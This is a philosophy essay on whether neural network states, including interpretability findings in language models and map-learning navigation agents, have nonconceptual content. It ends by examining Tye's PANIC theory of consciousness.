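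The most informative experiment used sentences that end just before an hour, such as "The train leaves on Wednesday at around". Moving the state halfway to the next day changed the predicted hour by less than 0.02 hours. An equally large move in a direction off the circle, which the researchers had found by comparing late times with early ones, changed it by one to two hours. So the model does represent the time of day, but off the circle. When a prompt left the day uncertain, as in "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday, her flight leaves", the state stayed in line with one of the two days and moved in towards the centre, so uncertainty did not produce states between the days either.

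There is always a point halfway between two vectors, but it may not represent anything. A smooth curve drawn through seven points, one for each day of the week, is therefore no evidence of fine-grained content. This criticism is easy to make here because the days of the week are discrete, and Gupta and colleagues leave continuous subjects such as colour to later work.

Models' representations of numbers have a more complicated structure. In *Weber's Law in Transformer Magnitude Representations* (2026), the logarithm of a number's size accounts for 55 to 63 per cent of the variation in the distances between the models' states for different numbers, and its number of digits accounts for 8 to 15 per cent. On a logarithmic scale, 10 is as far from 20 as 100 is from 200, so ratios matter more than differences, as they do for the pigeon. The helix that Kantamneni and Tegmark found combines a straight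 line, on which 37 is next to 38, with circles that repeat every 2, 5, 10 and 100 numbers. On the circle for 10, 37 is in the same place as 27 and 47, so the helix reflects both the size of numbers and how people write them.

In GPT-J, one of the three models tested, replacing the real activations with the fitted helix restored most of the model's ability to add. On one measure, the full activations scored 8.34, the helix 7.21, and a general-purpose summary of the same size 6.13. The helix did worse than the general-purpose summary for multiplying by 1.5, whole-number division and solving a simple equation, so it is probably only part of how the model represents numbers.

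The best evidence that a model uses a continuous quantity comes from a more ordinary task, predicting line breaks. Documents such as old emails often break their lines at a fixed width, and a model that predicts such text has to predict the breaks, although it receives only tokens, not an image of the page. Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2026) studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku counts the characters in a line in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*. They found ten features that each respond to a range of counts, such as 35 to 55 or 45 to 65. The ranges get wider as the count rises, which is also common in biological perception of number.

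The average activation vectors for character counts from 1 to 150 lie along a twisting curve, and six dimensions capture 95 per cent of the variation among them. Removing these dimensions seriously worsened only the predictions of line breaks. Replacing the vector for one count with the vector for another changed whether the model broke the line. But the count is only approximate, since probes used to read it were typically off by about five characters. Claude has a different numeral for every count, so here its vocabulary is finer than its estimate, the reverse of the woman's situation with the paint chips.

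### Mallory and Maley on format

Circles, helices and single directions may not all work the same way. Mallory, in *Formats of representation in large language models*, argues that we should not expect a language model to have only one kind of vehicle or one format. Some vehicles are directions in activation space. Others are relations between vectors, which attention can measure. Older networks that compress a whole text into one vector have no operation for comparing the vectors of different words, so they cannot use any information those relations contain.

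Mallory distinguishes three formats. In a nominal format, the vehicles have no meaningful order. If a model's vocabulary gives "cat" the number 812 and "dog" the number 77, the difference between the numbers corresponds to nothing about cats and dogs. In an analogue format, the vehicles are arranged like the things they represent. In structural representation, relations between vehicles also represent relations between things, so the system must have operations that respond to the relations between vehicles.

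Maley, in *Structural Representation is Analog Representation*, argues that structural and analogue representation are the same kind. For Maley, a representation is analogue if some magnitude in it rises or falls with the magnitude it represents. The liquid in a thermometer gets higher as the temperature rises, while a digital display that changes from 14 to 15 only swaps one pattern for another. The change need not be smooth, since a clock hand that ticks once a second still moves further as more time passes. A black-and-white photograph extends the idea to more dimensions, because positions on the paper correspond to positions in the scene and the shade at each point varies with the brightness at the corresponding point. Maley identifies the two kinds because maps, the standard example of structural representation, also preserve structure in this way.

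Mallory originally required each vehicle to match a different thing, but now accepts Maley's point that this is too strict. For example, a thermometer that moves in one-degree steps still represents temperature, even though it represents 20.1 and 20.2 degrees by the same height.

Mallory and Maley still disagree about whether a system has to use the relations between its representations. Suppose a house has one thermometer indoors and one outdoors, and each controls its own alarm. Both are analogue, but nothing compares them. Suppose we then add a device that opens a window when the indoor column is higher than the outdoor one. The difference in height now represents a difference in temperature. Mallory would say that structural representation begins only at this point. Maley treats use as part of a separate question, which is what makes something a representation. I think the example favours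 Mallory, because each column was already a representation in use before anything compared them. Shea also distinguishes using representations from using the relations between them, and points out that an orderly arrangement can also help representations from different families interact, for instance when a system does addition.

This distinction matters for interpreting the weekday circle. Engels and colleagues showed that later layers use a state's position on the circle to identify the day the prompt mentioned. The layers could do this even if the days were in a random order, so the result does not show that the model uses the distances between days. Gupta and colleagues cite work by Sheridan Feucht and others, who found that Llama solves weekday arithmetic problems by adding in base 10 rather than with the circle. If so, the days have an analogue arrangement in Llama that does not contribute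 to the arithmetic.

### From format to content

A network's vehicles can be analogue without their content being nonconceptual. A thermometer that stands at 23 degrees and a note that reads "23 °C" can convey the same thing, and a state on the weekday circle may mean no more than the word "Tuesday". Nonconceptual content doesn't need an analogue vehicle either, since the depth network's estimates are strings of binary digits.

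Vernazzani and Coelho Mollo, in *The Formats of Cognitive Representation*, explain that theorists define formats by the contents, the vehicles or the mapping between the two. They themselves define a format by the operations its vehicles can undergo. If vehicles and operations define a format, the format does not by itself determine content. Peacocke has more recently defined analogue representation by its content, as the representation of magnitudes by magnitudes. This definition connects format with content, but it does not make the content nonconceptual, because people also have beliefs about magnitudes.

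The inference therefore needs a further premise, such as Toribio's claim that the structure of a representation helps to determine its content if that structure helps to explain behaviour. Vernazzani and Coelho Mollo discuss a possible example. Female baboons keep track of a complicated ranking of individuals and families, and the philosopher Elisabeth Camp suggests that they represent it in something like a tree diagram. When one baboon moves up in the tree, all her relations to the others change at once, whereas a baboon with a list of sentences would have to revise them one by one. The format explains why baboons adjust so quickly. Given Toribio's premise, the tree therefore has a different kind of content from the list. Stalnaker would say that they have the same content, because they are accurate in exactly the same possible worlds.

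Beck's argument about pigeons uses a different premise, that a state is not conceptual if it fails to recombine. Analogue states may often fail to recombine, but a researcher has to test for this, because the argument depends on the failure and not on the analogue format.

The state view still needs the premise that the system could be in the state without having the relevant concepts. Claude's character count is a promising case. Claude can discuss numbers, but Gurnee and colleagues mention that even tiny models can learn to break lines in the right place. If tiny models do this with a similar internal count, and are too limited to have number concepts by all but the weakest standards, then the count does not depend on having those concepts, and its content is nonconceptual in Claude as well. This argument does not depend on the shape of the curve, and would work equally well if the models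 stored the count in binary.

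## Content in a system that has no concepts

The argument about Claude's character count relied on tiny models that have no number concepts but still represent how long a line is. If those models have no concepts of any kind, the argument depends on the autonomy thesis, the claim that a creature with no concepts can have states with nonconceptual content. The example of the woman with the paint chips doesn't support this thesis, because she has thousands of other concepts, and someone could hold that her experience has content only because she has them. Many image classifiers plausibly have no concepts by all but the weakest standards, so if the autonomy thesis is false, their states have no content.

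Bermúdez and Macpherson defend the thesis by pointing to animals. On their view, creatures without language have no concepts, but we can't explain what some of them do without saying how they represent their surroundings. If so, these animals' states have content that must be nonconceptual. Someone with a lower standard for concepts could reply, as Spelke does about infants, that the animals have a few concepts. That reply is less appealing for an image classifier, but a classifier also does much less that needs to be explained by how it represents things.

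### Peacocke's argument against autonomy

In 1992 Peacocke argued that the autonomy thesis is false. His argument, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarises, is about spatial content:

1. A creature's states have genuine spatial content only if it grasps its surroundings in at least a minimally objective way.
2. To do that, it must be able to use those states to build and update a single map of its surroundings, and to re-identify places on it.
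3. It can do this only if it represents its own changing position as well as the layout.
4. Representing its own position takes at least a rudimentary concept of itself, a first-person concept.
5. So a creature with no concepts has no states with genuine spatial content.

Suppose a rat passes a stone on its left, turns round and passes it again on its right. To register that this is the same stone in the same place, the rat has to allow for its own turn. Otherwise it can't distinguish this case from passing two stones, or one stone that moved. This is the point of step 3. Peacocke concluded that nobody can fully explain nonconceptual content without mentioning conceptual content, not that perception is entirely conceptual.

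Bermúdez replied in 1994 that step 4 is false. He agrees that representing the layout and representing one's own place in it go together, but he thinks a creature can do both from what he calls a nonconceptual point of view. The generality constraint helps to show why this is plausible. Someone with a first-person concept can think that she is hungry, that she was ill last week or that she is taller than her brother. The rat may use information about its own position only to choose which way to turn, which is enough for finding its way but does not give it a component it could use in any thought about itself.

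Peacocke at first rejected this reply, but by 2002 he had accepted it, and the autonomy thesis with it. He gave up only step 4. He still held that spatial content depends on the abilities in steps 2 and 3, but now thought that a creature could have those abilities without any concept of itself. So the thesis he accepted does not imply that every system that processes pictures has spatial content.

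By then Peacocke was also relying on the thesis that creatures without concepts can have content. In *Does Perception have a Nonconceptual Content?* (2001), he argues that humans and other animals can share the perception of, say, a flat brown surface at a certain distance. If the animals have no concepts, the shared content is nonconceptual in humans too. Even if the thesis is true, this argument, like the argument from fine grain, supports only the state view.

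### An image classifier

A standard image classifier processes each picture separately and retains nothing from one to the next. Given two photographs of a street, taken from opposite ends, it may label both "street", but it cannot register that they show the same street, because it has no map to update and no position to track. It therefore fails at step 2, before the question of a first-person concept arises, so Peacocke's change of mind does not affect the result. A classifier that only outputs a label also fails Evans's easier condition, that the state be linked with spatial behaviour.

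But Peacocke's steps cover only spatial content. A state could represent a picture as containing a train without representing where the train is relative to the network. On the functional theories of content, a state that training selected for responding to trains can have this content, and it misrepresents the picture when a bus activates it. A follower of Peacocke could object that trains are objects in space, so a system with no grasp of space represents at most a trainlike pattern. Classifiers that seem to rely on textures nobody has a word for give this objection some support. But a state can also be wrong about whether a picture contains a trainlike pattern, so it would still have content, though narrower content.

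By the weakest standard for concepts, the classifier has the concept *train*. But if an early layer responds to edges and no output sorts anything by its edges, the network lacks the concept *edge* even by this standard, and any content its early states have about edges is nonconceptual. This conclusion does not depend on the autonomy thesis, because the network has other concepts.

### Agents that learn maps

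A network that has to find its way around is a better candidate for spatial content. In *Emergence of Maps in the Memories of Blind Navigation Agents*, Wijmans, Savva and colleagues (2023) trained agents to reach a given point, such as five metres north and two metres west of the start, in simulated copies of real buildings. The agents could not see or feel anything. Their only sensor measured how far they had moved and turned since the start. At each step an agent could go forward 25 centimetres, turn 10 degrees left or right, or stop. Its network had a memory, a set of activations that it updated at every step. Training rewarded the agent for getting closer to the goal and for reaching it. Neither the network's design nor the reward involved a map.

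The agents reached the goal 95.1 per cent of the time in buildings they had never entered. They almost always failed when Wijmans and colleagues limited their memory to the current step, and performance kept improving as the researchers extended it to about a thousand steps. The agents took roundabout routes because they could not see and had to find walls by bumping into them. They scored 62.9 per cent on a measure where 100 per cent means always taking the shortest path.

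To find out what the memory contained, Wijmans and colleagues copied an agent's final memory into a second agent, which they had trained to make the same trip using a memory of this kind. The second agent scored 85.0 per cent. With an empty memory it scored about 13 points lower, and a memory from an untrained network moved along the same route was no better than an empty one. The copied memory helped just as much on the journey back. The second agent left out the first one's detours and also took shortcuts through space that the first had never crossed.

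The researchers also trained a separate network to draw a floor plan from the agent's memory. The overlap between its plans and the real ones (shared area divided by total area) was 32.5 per cent, compared with 12.5 per cent when it used the untrained network's memory. Some of the detail must come from what the drawing network had learned about houses in general, such as that walls often run parallel. But it had the same chance to learn this in both cases, so the difference comes from the agent's memory.

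These agents do much of what step 2 requires. Chrisley's mapping network had to learn each route over thousands of passes, whereas these agents build up a usable record of a new building while moving through it. They can re-identify places and track their own position more easily than a rat can, because their sensor is perfectly accurate and gives the same coordinates whenever they return to a place. When Wijmans and colleagues trained the second agent to manage without the sensor, it could still often complete trips of up to about five metres, so it must have kept some track of its position from its own movements. Wijmans and colleagues acknowledge that their agents lack a "cognitive map" in one influential sense, which requires an animal to reach its goal from any starting place without being told where that place is.

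Two other experiments come closer to showing self-location. Lin, Yiu and Leibold (2025), in *Emergence of Spatial Representation in an Actor-Critic Agent with Hippocampus-Inspired Sequence Generator*, put an agent at random places in a virtual maze with an invisible goal. The agent had to work out where it was from a first-person view alone. Some of its units came to respond at particular places, like the cells in a rat's hippocampus. When Lin and colleagues scrambled the outgoing connections of the 32 units that carried the most information about place, the average journey grew from 1,065 frames to 2,794. Scrambling the 32 that carried the least had no effect. But the agent took about 350 million frames to learn one maze, and about 50 million more when the goal moved, so it is a poor example of updating a map.

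Simmons-Edler, Berg and colleagues (2025), in *Deep RL Needs Deep Behavior Analysis*, studied agents that searched for food and water and avoided predators in a large arena, seeing only a small part of it at a time. After exploring a new arena, the agents went straight back to places they had found earlier. They tended to avoid places where they had met more predators, which is good evidence that they connected a place with what had happened there. A simple decoder could read off an agent's position 50 to 100 steps in the past or future. But the researchers had trained these agents to predict their own position as well as to survive. When agents were trained without that extra task, the decoder did no better than chance, and the agents did worse in large arenas.

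| What Peacocke requires | Image classifier | Wijmans and colleagues | Lin and colleagues | Simmons-Edler and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Updating a map | No | Yes, in new buildings | Only through retraining | Yes, in new arenas |
| Re-identifying places | No | By coordinates from a sensor | By sight, in one maze | Yes, by returning to them |
| Keeping track of its own position | No | Mostly from a sensor, but without it on short trips | By sight | Yes, after training on that task |
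| First-person concept (1992 only) | No | No evidence | No evidence | No evidence |

No agent meets the first three conditions entirely unaided, but the foraging agents come close. They learned to track their position because researchers rewarded them for it, and it is hard to see why that should matter. Someone who still accepts step 4 has to say either that these small networks have a concept of themselves or that their states do not represent places. The second option is awkward, because an agent's choice of route depends on where things are and on what it has encountered there.

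*Shared Spatial Memory Through Predictive Coding* (2025) reports a result that bears on step 4. When two agents explored a maze together, some units in an agent's network responded when that agent passed a certain spot but hardly at all when its partner did. The network thus distinguishes its own agent's position from the partner's. This may simply be because what an agent senses changes when it moves but may change little when its partner moves. The philosopher Kristina Musholt argues that such information is about the subject without containing anything that refers to the subject. Similarly, a blind agent's position sensor does not need to indicate whose position it reports, because it reports only that agent's. This fits Bermúdez's claim that self-location needs no first-person concept, though Musholt would not call it self-consciousness.

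Training does not always produce a map. Wijmans and colleagues repeated the floor-plan test with agents that had a depth camera, and the results were mixed. On one measure, the plans derived from the untrained network's memory were slightly better than those from the trained network's. An agent that can see the room may have less need to remember it. Even when a network does form a map, the map may not guide behaviour. *Automated mapping of virtual environments with visual predictive coding* (2023) describes a network that learns to predict the views along paths through a Minecraft landscape. A search algorithm chooses the paths, so the network's states lack the link with behaviour that Evans requires.

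### States that beliefs cannot reach

A navigating agent's memory guides everything the agent does, so it is natural to say that the agent itself represents the building. An edge detector in the early layers of a classifier is more like a zero-crossing state in human vision. Even if such states have more than "as if" content, it is still unclear whose concepts matter. The person may have no concept of a zero-crossing, but a critic could reply that her visual system has one.

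The usual argument that subpersonal states are nonconceptual rests on their isolation from the person's beliefs. If having a concept depends partly on how beliefs connect with one another, as Crane holds, then the rules of grammar in a speaker's head, for example, lack the connections that concepts require. She cannot combine these rules with her beliefs to draw new conclusions, and if a linguist persuades her of a false theory of grammar, she goes on speaking as before. The content of these states therefore cannot depend on her concepts.

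The argument involves two kinds of insulation: beliefs do not alter the state, and the person cannot use the state in reasoning. Athanassios Raftopoulos and Vincent Müller made the first kind central in 2006. They reviewed evidence that early vision, including the mechanisms that track objects through space and time, works from the incoming image without using what the perceiver knows or believes. They claimed that the existence of such mechanisms is necessary and sufficient for nonconceptual content. In *Cognitive impenetrability, phenomenology, and nonconceptual content* (1999), Bermúdez had already connected Pylyshyn's similar account of early vision with a distinction in how visual experience seems to the perceiver.

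The drawing that looks like a vase at one moment and two faces the next suggests that nonconceptual content need not be insulated from concepts. Tye grants that a person's concept of a vase may help her see the vase. But someone without that concept could see the figure in the same way, so the content of the experience is nonconceptual even though a concept helped produce it.

The other case is memory colour. In a 2006 experiment by Thorsten Hansen and colleagues, people adjusted the colour of a pictured banana until it looked grey. They made it slightly blue, and when the picture was actually grey, it still looked yellowish to them. Their knowledge of bananas seems to have affected the colour they saw. Macpherson points out that someone who had never heard of bananas, and had no concept of the colour, could have the same type of experience. One could defend Raftopoulos and Müller by arguing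 that knowledge changed only what people judged, not what they saw, but this defence would not work for the vase.

In both cases a concept helps cause an experience that could have had other causes. Crane's definition depends on whether a state *requires* the concept, which the history of one occurrence does not show. Toribio has argued that Raftopoulos and Müller's claim fails even for early vision, and Raftopoulos has replied to this kind of criticism.

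Insulation does not seem sufficient either, at least if it only means that beliefs cannot alter the state. A fluent reader who sees the word "cheese" cannot help understanding it, whatever she believes or wants, yet she could not understand it without the concept *cheese*. Raftopoulos and Müller could reply that her understanding is not insulated in their sense, because she uses the concept in reaching it. But then insulation means that the system reaches the state without using concepts, which is close to what they set out to explain.

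### Insulation in networks

A feedforward classifier, in which signals travel only from input to output, has no beliefs that could alter its states. All its states are therefore insulated from belief, as a thermostat's are. Insulation was meant to distinguish perception from belief within one mind, but it can't distinguish any of the classifier's states from the others.

A more useful test is whether later stages of processing affect earlier ones. In a trained feedforward classifier they cannot, so labeling a picture "train" does not affect how the edge detectors respond to it. During training, though, the network's labeling errors are used to adjust the weights in every layer. A network that learned to sort breeds of dog may therefore have different early filters from one that learned to sort vehicles. The categories shape the filters during training, but not while the trained network processes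 a picture. The same could be true of a radiologist whose training has changed what she sees in an X-ray, so that change would not show that her early vision requires medical concepts.

Language models raise the opposite problem. They can follow instructions, and an instruction at the start of a prompt can affect almost all later processing. Suppose a user writes that "bank" will always mean the side of a river, and then adds the sentence "She walked to the bank." The instruction can change the model's state at "bank" in all but the earliest stage of processing. If the user writes the sentence first, however, the instruction can't change that state in most language models, because attention draws only on earlier positions in the text. The instruction can then affect only later states.

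If insulation determined whether a state is nonconceptual, the model's state at "bank" could be nonconceptual when the instruction comes after the sentence but not when it comes before it. Yet the model might be in the same state both times, for instance if the sentence is about someone fishing from the bank. Whether a model needs the concept *bank* to be in that state cannot depend on where the user put the instruction.

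Instructions may also be less like beliefs than like telling someone to look for the vase. The nearest thing a language model has to standing beliefs is the information in its weights, which also do the processing. Researchers who edit a stored fact, such as the city the Eiffel Tower is in, could check which states change for the same prompt. States in the layers before the edit cannot change, so they would count as insulated from that fact only because of where the model stores it.

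The second kind of insulation, in which the system cannot use a state in reasoning, seems more promising for language models. When Claude added 36 and 59, its estimate contributed to the answer but not to its explanation of the sum. If experiments showed that the estimate could affect sums and nothing else, it would resemble the speaker's rules of grammar. This would be evidence that the state does not depend on Claude's concept of an estimate, but not proof, because the reader's case shows that a state can be cut off from beliefs in one way and still need a concept.

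### Whether the contrast still has a point

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the notion of nonconceptual content as "essentially contrastive", because its significance depends on the account of concepts a theorist contrasts it with. This suggests an objection to applying the notion to a classifier. The word "nonconceptual" distinguishes some of a person's states from others, but in a system without concepts every state that has content has nonconceptual content, so the word appears to add nothing to "content".

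A contrast can be informative even when its two sides occur in different systems. Biologists say that bacteria reproduce asexually, which is informative because other organisms reproduce sexually, even though no bacterium does. Similarly, calling a classifier's content nonconceptual contrasts it with the content of human beliefs. If the classifier has no concepts, this description also commits the speaker to the autonomy thesis, which holds that a system can have nonconceptual content without having any concepts.

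How much the word "nonconceptual" adds depends on whether we take the state view or the content view. On the state view, it adds nothing once we know that the state has content and that the classifier has no concepts. The objection is then largely right about the classifier, and the hard question is whether the classifier's states have content. On the content view, the word also implies something about structure, for instance that the content is organised like a map rather than a sentence. That requires separate evidence. The navigation experiments provide some, since a memory that is equally useful in both directions, and for untried shortcuts, is more like a map than a list of turns.

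## What Tye's theory of consciousness requires

Whether content is nonconceptual matters a great deal in Michael Tye's theory of consciousness, though it may tell us little about a classifier. Tye, a philosopher at the University of Texas at Austin, set out the theory in *Ten Problems of Consciousness* (1995) and developed it in *Consciousness, Color, and Content* (2000). The theory concerns phenomenal character, which is what it is like to have an experience, such as how pain feels or how red looks. Tye proposed that phenomenal character is poised, abstract, nonconceptual, intentional content, or PANIC.

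The theory is a form of representationalism because it explains how an experience feels by what it represents. Tye supports it with what he calls the transparency of experience. If the woman with the paint chips tries to attend to her experience of red29, she finds only the colour and shape of the chip, and no quality of the experience itself. Tye infers that any two experiences that feel different must also differ in what they represent.

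It is also a first-order theory, which means an experience only has to represent the world or the body. Higher-order theories also require the subject to represent her own mental state. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Higher-Order Theories of Consciousness* groups Tye with Dretske and Robert Kirk, who hold that a state is conscious if it is poised to affect the organism's decisions.

### Poised, abstract, nonconceptual, intentional

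*Intentional* content is content in the ordinary sense, which can be inaccurate. Tye includes the word to rule out explaining phenomenal character by qualities that represent nothing. He argues that even pain has intentional content, although an ache does not seem to be about anything. A pain in the toe, for example, represents damage or disturbance in the toe. On this view, a person who feels pain in an amputated leg is in a state with inaccurate content.

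*Abstract* content does not involve any particular object. The woman's experience would feel the same if someone secretly swapped her chip for another of exactly the same shade, or if she were hallucinating a chip. Tye concludes that the content responsible for the feel is that some surface of a certain shade is in front of her.

In 1995, Tye explained *nonconceptual* content as content involving features for which the subject need not have matching concepts. This condition is meant partly to exclude beliefs. A person in the dark who believes that her front door is red represents the colour, and her belief can affect her decisions, but nothing looks red to her. Tye also thought that we can experience features we have no concepts for, partly because colour vision is so fine-grained. The condition is especially important to his account of pain, because babies and dogs feel pain, and if pain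 represents bodily damage, they must be able to represent damage without having a concept of it.

*Poised* content belongs to the output of a sensory system and is available to affect beliefs and desires directly. Marr's zero-crossings fail this condition because only later stages of vision use them. Tye thinks blindsight fails it too, because patients guess correctly when prompted but do not come to believe, on the basis of what they see, that something is there.

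Content can be ready to affect beliefs without actually doing so. In *Nonconceptual Content, Richness, and Fineness of Grain* (2006), Tye discusses a 1960 experiment by George Sperling that illustrates this, although Tye uses it for another purpose. Sperling showed people three rows of four letters for 50 milliseconds. When he asked for all the letters, they could name at most a third of them. In another condition, a tone indicated which row to report, and they usually named at least three of its four letters. The tone came after the letters had disappeared, so they must have kept information about all three rows. On Tye's theory, a letter that people don't report can still contribute to their experience, because it could have affected their beliefs if they had attended to its row.

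Tye argues that people kept a visual appearance of the letters, which still seemed to be there for about a third of a second. People did worse when a bright field immediately followed the letters, just as projected text is harder to read in a brighter room. Tye takes the experiment to show that experience contains more than people can turn into beliefs in the time available. He does not treat it as evidence of nonconceptual content, because this could also be true of an entirely conceptual experience.

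Tye supports the nonconceptual condition by appealing to colour experience. McDowell answers the argument from fine grain by crediting the perceiver with the concept *that shade*. Tye objects that a very small child can see a particular red without having the concept *shade*, which requires understanding that red29 is a shade and red is not. He suspects that some high-school students lack the concept. He also objects that *that colour* and *that red* would do equally well, and nothing determines which of these concepts the perceiver's experience uses.

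### Tracking under optimal conditions

Tye needs a theory of what makes a state represent one thing instead of another. His definition in *Ten Problems of Consciousness* is roughly this:

*A state S represents that P if and only if, under optimal conditions, S would occur in the creature when and only when P is the case, and because P is the case.*

Suppose the woman looks at a white chip under a red lamp, and it looks red to her. In ordinary light, that visual state would occur only when she was looking at something red, and because the thing was red. The state therefore inaccurately represents the chip as red. The definition allows misrepresentation because it concerns what would happen under optimal conditions, which may differ from the actual ones.

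For an evolved animal, Tye takes optimal conditions to be those in which its senses work as they were designed to in a suitable environment. Swampman, Donald Davidson's imaginary duplicate of a person that forms by chance when lightning strikes a swamp, is a problem for this account because nothing designed its senses. Tye wanted to allow that Swampman has experiences, so he later said that for such a creature the relevant conditions are those in which it functions well in its surroundings.

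One could extend the definition to networks by counting the conditions a network was trained for as optimal. A classifier that labels a panda as a gibbon because someone has added misleading noise would then be in a state that misrepresents the picture. The words "because P is the case" would help with Freiesleben's example, in which basketballs are the only orange things in the pictures. A state that occurs because of the colour represents orange, even if it occurs when and only when there is a basketball.

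This requirement is easier to meet than those of the functional theories of content, since the state does not have to help the system or exist because it has helped. By this definition, even Crane's tree rings represent the tree's age, at least in good growing conditions. Tye can accept this because the other conditions in his formula exclude trees.

### Arrays

Tye also proposed, based on Marr's account of how vision represents surfaces, that the vehicle of a visual experience is something like a grid. Each cell is dedicated to one line of sight and contains symbols for what lies in that direction, such as the distance, orientation and colour of the nearest surface. Further processing groups cells into regions and labels their shapes. For bodily sensations, he proposed a similar grid whose cells correspond to parts of the body.

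Convolutional networks have a similar arrangement, because their filters produce a list of numbers for each area of the picture. A network that estimates depth and surface orientation is closer still, because its numbers stand for the same things as Tye's symbols. The cells of his grid don't have to be next to one another in the brain, so it doesn't matter how a computer stores the numbers. Such a grid is a suitable vehicle for content, but whether that content is nonconceptual and poised depends on the rest of the system.

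### A coarse-grained content

By 2006 Tye had come to find the usual definition of nonconceptual content unsatisfactory, because it leaves open whether this content is the same as a thought's content, different but equally fine-grained, or more coarse-grained.

Contents are finely divided if there can be two ways of representing the same thing. Coriander and cilantro are the same herb, but someone can believe that coriander is a spice without believing that cilantro is. Tye says that the two thoughts have different contents because they contain different concepts. He doubts that anything could divide the content of a perceptual state so finely if the state does not use concepts. If something did, he sees no reason to deny that the content was conceptual.

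Tye therefore proposes that experiences have coarse-grained contents, which he calls "robustly nonconceptual". These contents are possible states of affairs made up of things, properties and relations in the world. Philosophers call such contents Russellian, after Bertrand Russell, who thought that propositions could contain the objects they are about. On this view, two experiences that represent the same surface as having the same properties have the same content, because the content doesn't include a way of presenting the surface.

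Tye can consistently say both that experience has coarse-grained content and that it is too fine-grained for our concepts. The content is coarse-grained in that it allows only one way to represent each shade. The shades red27 and red29 are different properties, so an experience of one still has a different content from an experience of the other. Experience is therefore fine-grained in how many shades it distinguishes.

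Mach's tile, which can look like a tilted square or an upright diamond, is the main test of this proposal. Being square and being a regular diamond are the same property, so Peacocke concluded that the content must include the way the property appears. Tye argues that other properties make the difference. The tile looks tilted, with an inclined base, when it looks square, and upright when it looks like a diamond. He compares this with seeing and touching a square box. Sight and touch both represent its shape, but sight also represents its colour, and touch its temperature.

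Peacocke had objected that floor tiles can look square without looking tilted, and that psychologists use symmetry to explain why a shape can switch between looking square and looking like a diamond. Tye replies that he can accept the psychologists' explanation, because looking tilted to the right goes with looking symmetrical about an axis that leans to the right. He says that if the floor tiles look square, they look symmetrical about such an axis and therefore do look tilted. This is less convincing, since people may sincerely say that the tiles don't look tilted. But Tye doesn't need the claim about tilt. If the experience represents one symmetry when the tile looks square and another when it looks like a diamond, the two experiences already represent different properties.

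Alex Byrne suggested a harder case to Tye, in which nine dots look first like three rows of three and then like three columns of three. Any pattern with three rows of three also has three columns of three. Tye answers that the dots look divided into rows the first time and into columns the second, and that these are different properties because some patterns with three rows have four columns.

Tye says it makes no difference to his argument whether the contents are Russellian or, as Stalnaker holds, sets of possible worlds, but it seems to matter here. If both experiences represent the position of every dot, they are accurate in the same worlds, since in each of those worlds the dots divide into three rows and also into three columns. On Stalnaker's view, their contents would then be identical. Tye's answer works only if the properties themselves are parts of the content.

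Researchers could look for a similar switch in some neural networks. A feedforward classifier with fixed weights computes the same activations each time it receives the picture of the tile, so its state cannot switch as a person's experience does. It may have features for both symmetries, one, or neither. If later signals or instructions can influence a network, a researcher could ask it about a diamond and then about a square, and check whether the feature for one symmetry weakens as the other strengthens. On Tye's account, that would be a change in what the network represents about the tile, provided that the features meet his definition of content.

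### Byrne's objection

Byrne's main objection to Tye's theory concerns the word "nonconceptual". If belief has Russellian content too, the woman's experience of a surface as red29 has the same content as the belief that it is red29, held by a colour scientist who cannot see it. Only the belief requires the concept red29, so "nonconceptual" describes the woman's experience as a state and not its content, as the state view holds.

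The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy attributes to Byrne and others a reason to expect perception and belief to share contents. Someone who takes her experience at face value seems to believe the very thing she perceives. This is harder to understand if perception and belief have fundamentally different kinds of content.

The objection matters more to Tye than to most defenders of nonconceptual content, because he identified phenomenal character with a content. If the scientist's belief has the same content as the woman's experience, and can affect his other beliefs and desires, it is unclear why the surface does not look red29 to him. Tye could say that the belief is not the output of a sensory system, or that it requires a concept. Either answer would distinguish the two states, but would make phenomenal character depend on what kind of state has the content, and not only on the content.

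Tye concedes much of this in his 2006 paper. He points out that, on the usual definition of nonconceptual content, the content of someone's experience could also be the content of one of her own thoughts. Robustly nonconceptual content is meant to solve this problem. If thoughts have fine-grained contents and experiences have coarse-grained ones, the scientist's belief and the woman's experience no longer share a content. But this solution depends on Tye's view of thought. Philosophers who think that beliefs have Russellian contents will see no difference between the two kinds of content, and neither will Stalnaker.

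If Byrne is right, there is no special kind of content for researchers to find inside a network. They can ask what a state represents, and separately whether the network could be in that state without having the relevant concepts. Measuring a single activation vector could not answer the second question, because the answer depends on what the rest of the network can do.

Tye's own account leads to much the same result. Whatever tracks coriander also tracks cilantro, because they are the same plant, so a state whose content comes only from tracking has coarse-grained content. Once a researcher has shown that a feature in a vision network represents something by Tye's definition, they need no further evidence that its content is nonconceptual. Showing that the content is fine-grained would take more, for example evidence that the network treats coriander and cilantro as possibly different plants.

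### Applying the conditions to a network feature

Suppose a network has a feature for some property of a picture, such as a colour or the slope of a surface. It is easiest to ask first whether the feature has content at all, because the other three conditions specify the kind of content needed.

The feature has *intentional* content by Tye's definition if its score is high because the property is present and, in the conditions for which training prepared the network, would be high only when the property is present. Many features of vision networks plausibly meet this definition. For a model that receives only text, it is still unclear whether a state tracks a city or the words people use about it.

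Most features would have *abstract* content. A feature for red responds to any red thing, so its content does not involve a particular object. The Golden Gate Bridge feature may be an exception. If it represents that one bridge, and not just a certain appearance, then on Tye's theory its content cannot be part of any phenomenal character.

If a network has no concepts, any content it has is nonconceptual. But to establish that a state of a large language model has nonconceptual content, someone has to show that the state does not depend on the model's concepts.

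For the content to be *poised*, the feature must belong to the output of something like a sensory system, and the network must have beliefs and desires that the feature stands ready to affect. Evidence that later layers use the feature is not enough. Tye explains why in his interview with Daniel Oppenheimer, *How Can We Tell if a Machine is Conscious?* (2026), using the example of a hunting leech. Some of the leech's receptors respond to vibrations that its prey makes in the ground, others respond to the prey's scent, and both make the leech move automatically. Tye compares it to an automatic door, which opens when someone stands in front of it but does not want or decide to open. He concludes that leeches are not conscious, because no beliefs or desires come between what their receptors detect and what they do.

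By Tye's definition of content, the leech's inner states may well represent vibrations, and they surely do so without concepts. So on his theory, nonconceptual content is not sufficient for consciousness, even in a living animal whose behaviour depends on that content. The table compares the leech's states with others discussed earlier.

| State | Is its content nonconceptual? | Is its content poised? |
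|---|---|---|
| A person's zero-crossing state | Yes | No, because only later stages of vision use it |
| A leech's response to vibrations | Yes, if it has content | No, because the leech has no beliefs or desires |
| An edge feature in an image classifier | Yes, if it has content | No, unless the classifier has beliefs and desires |
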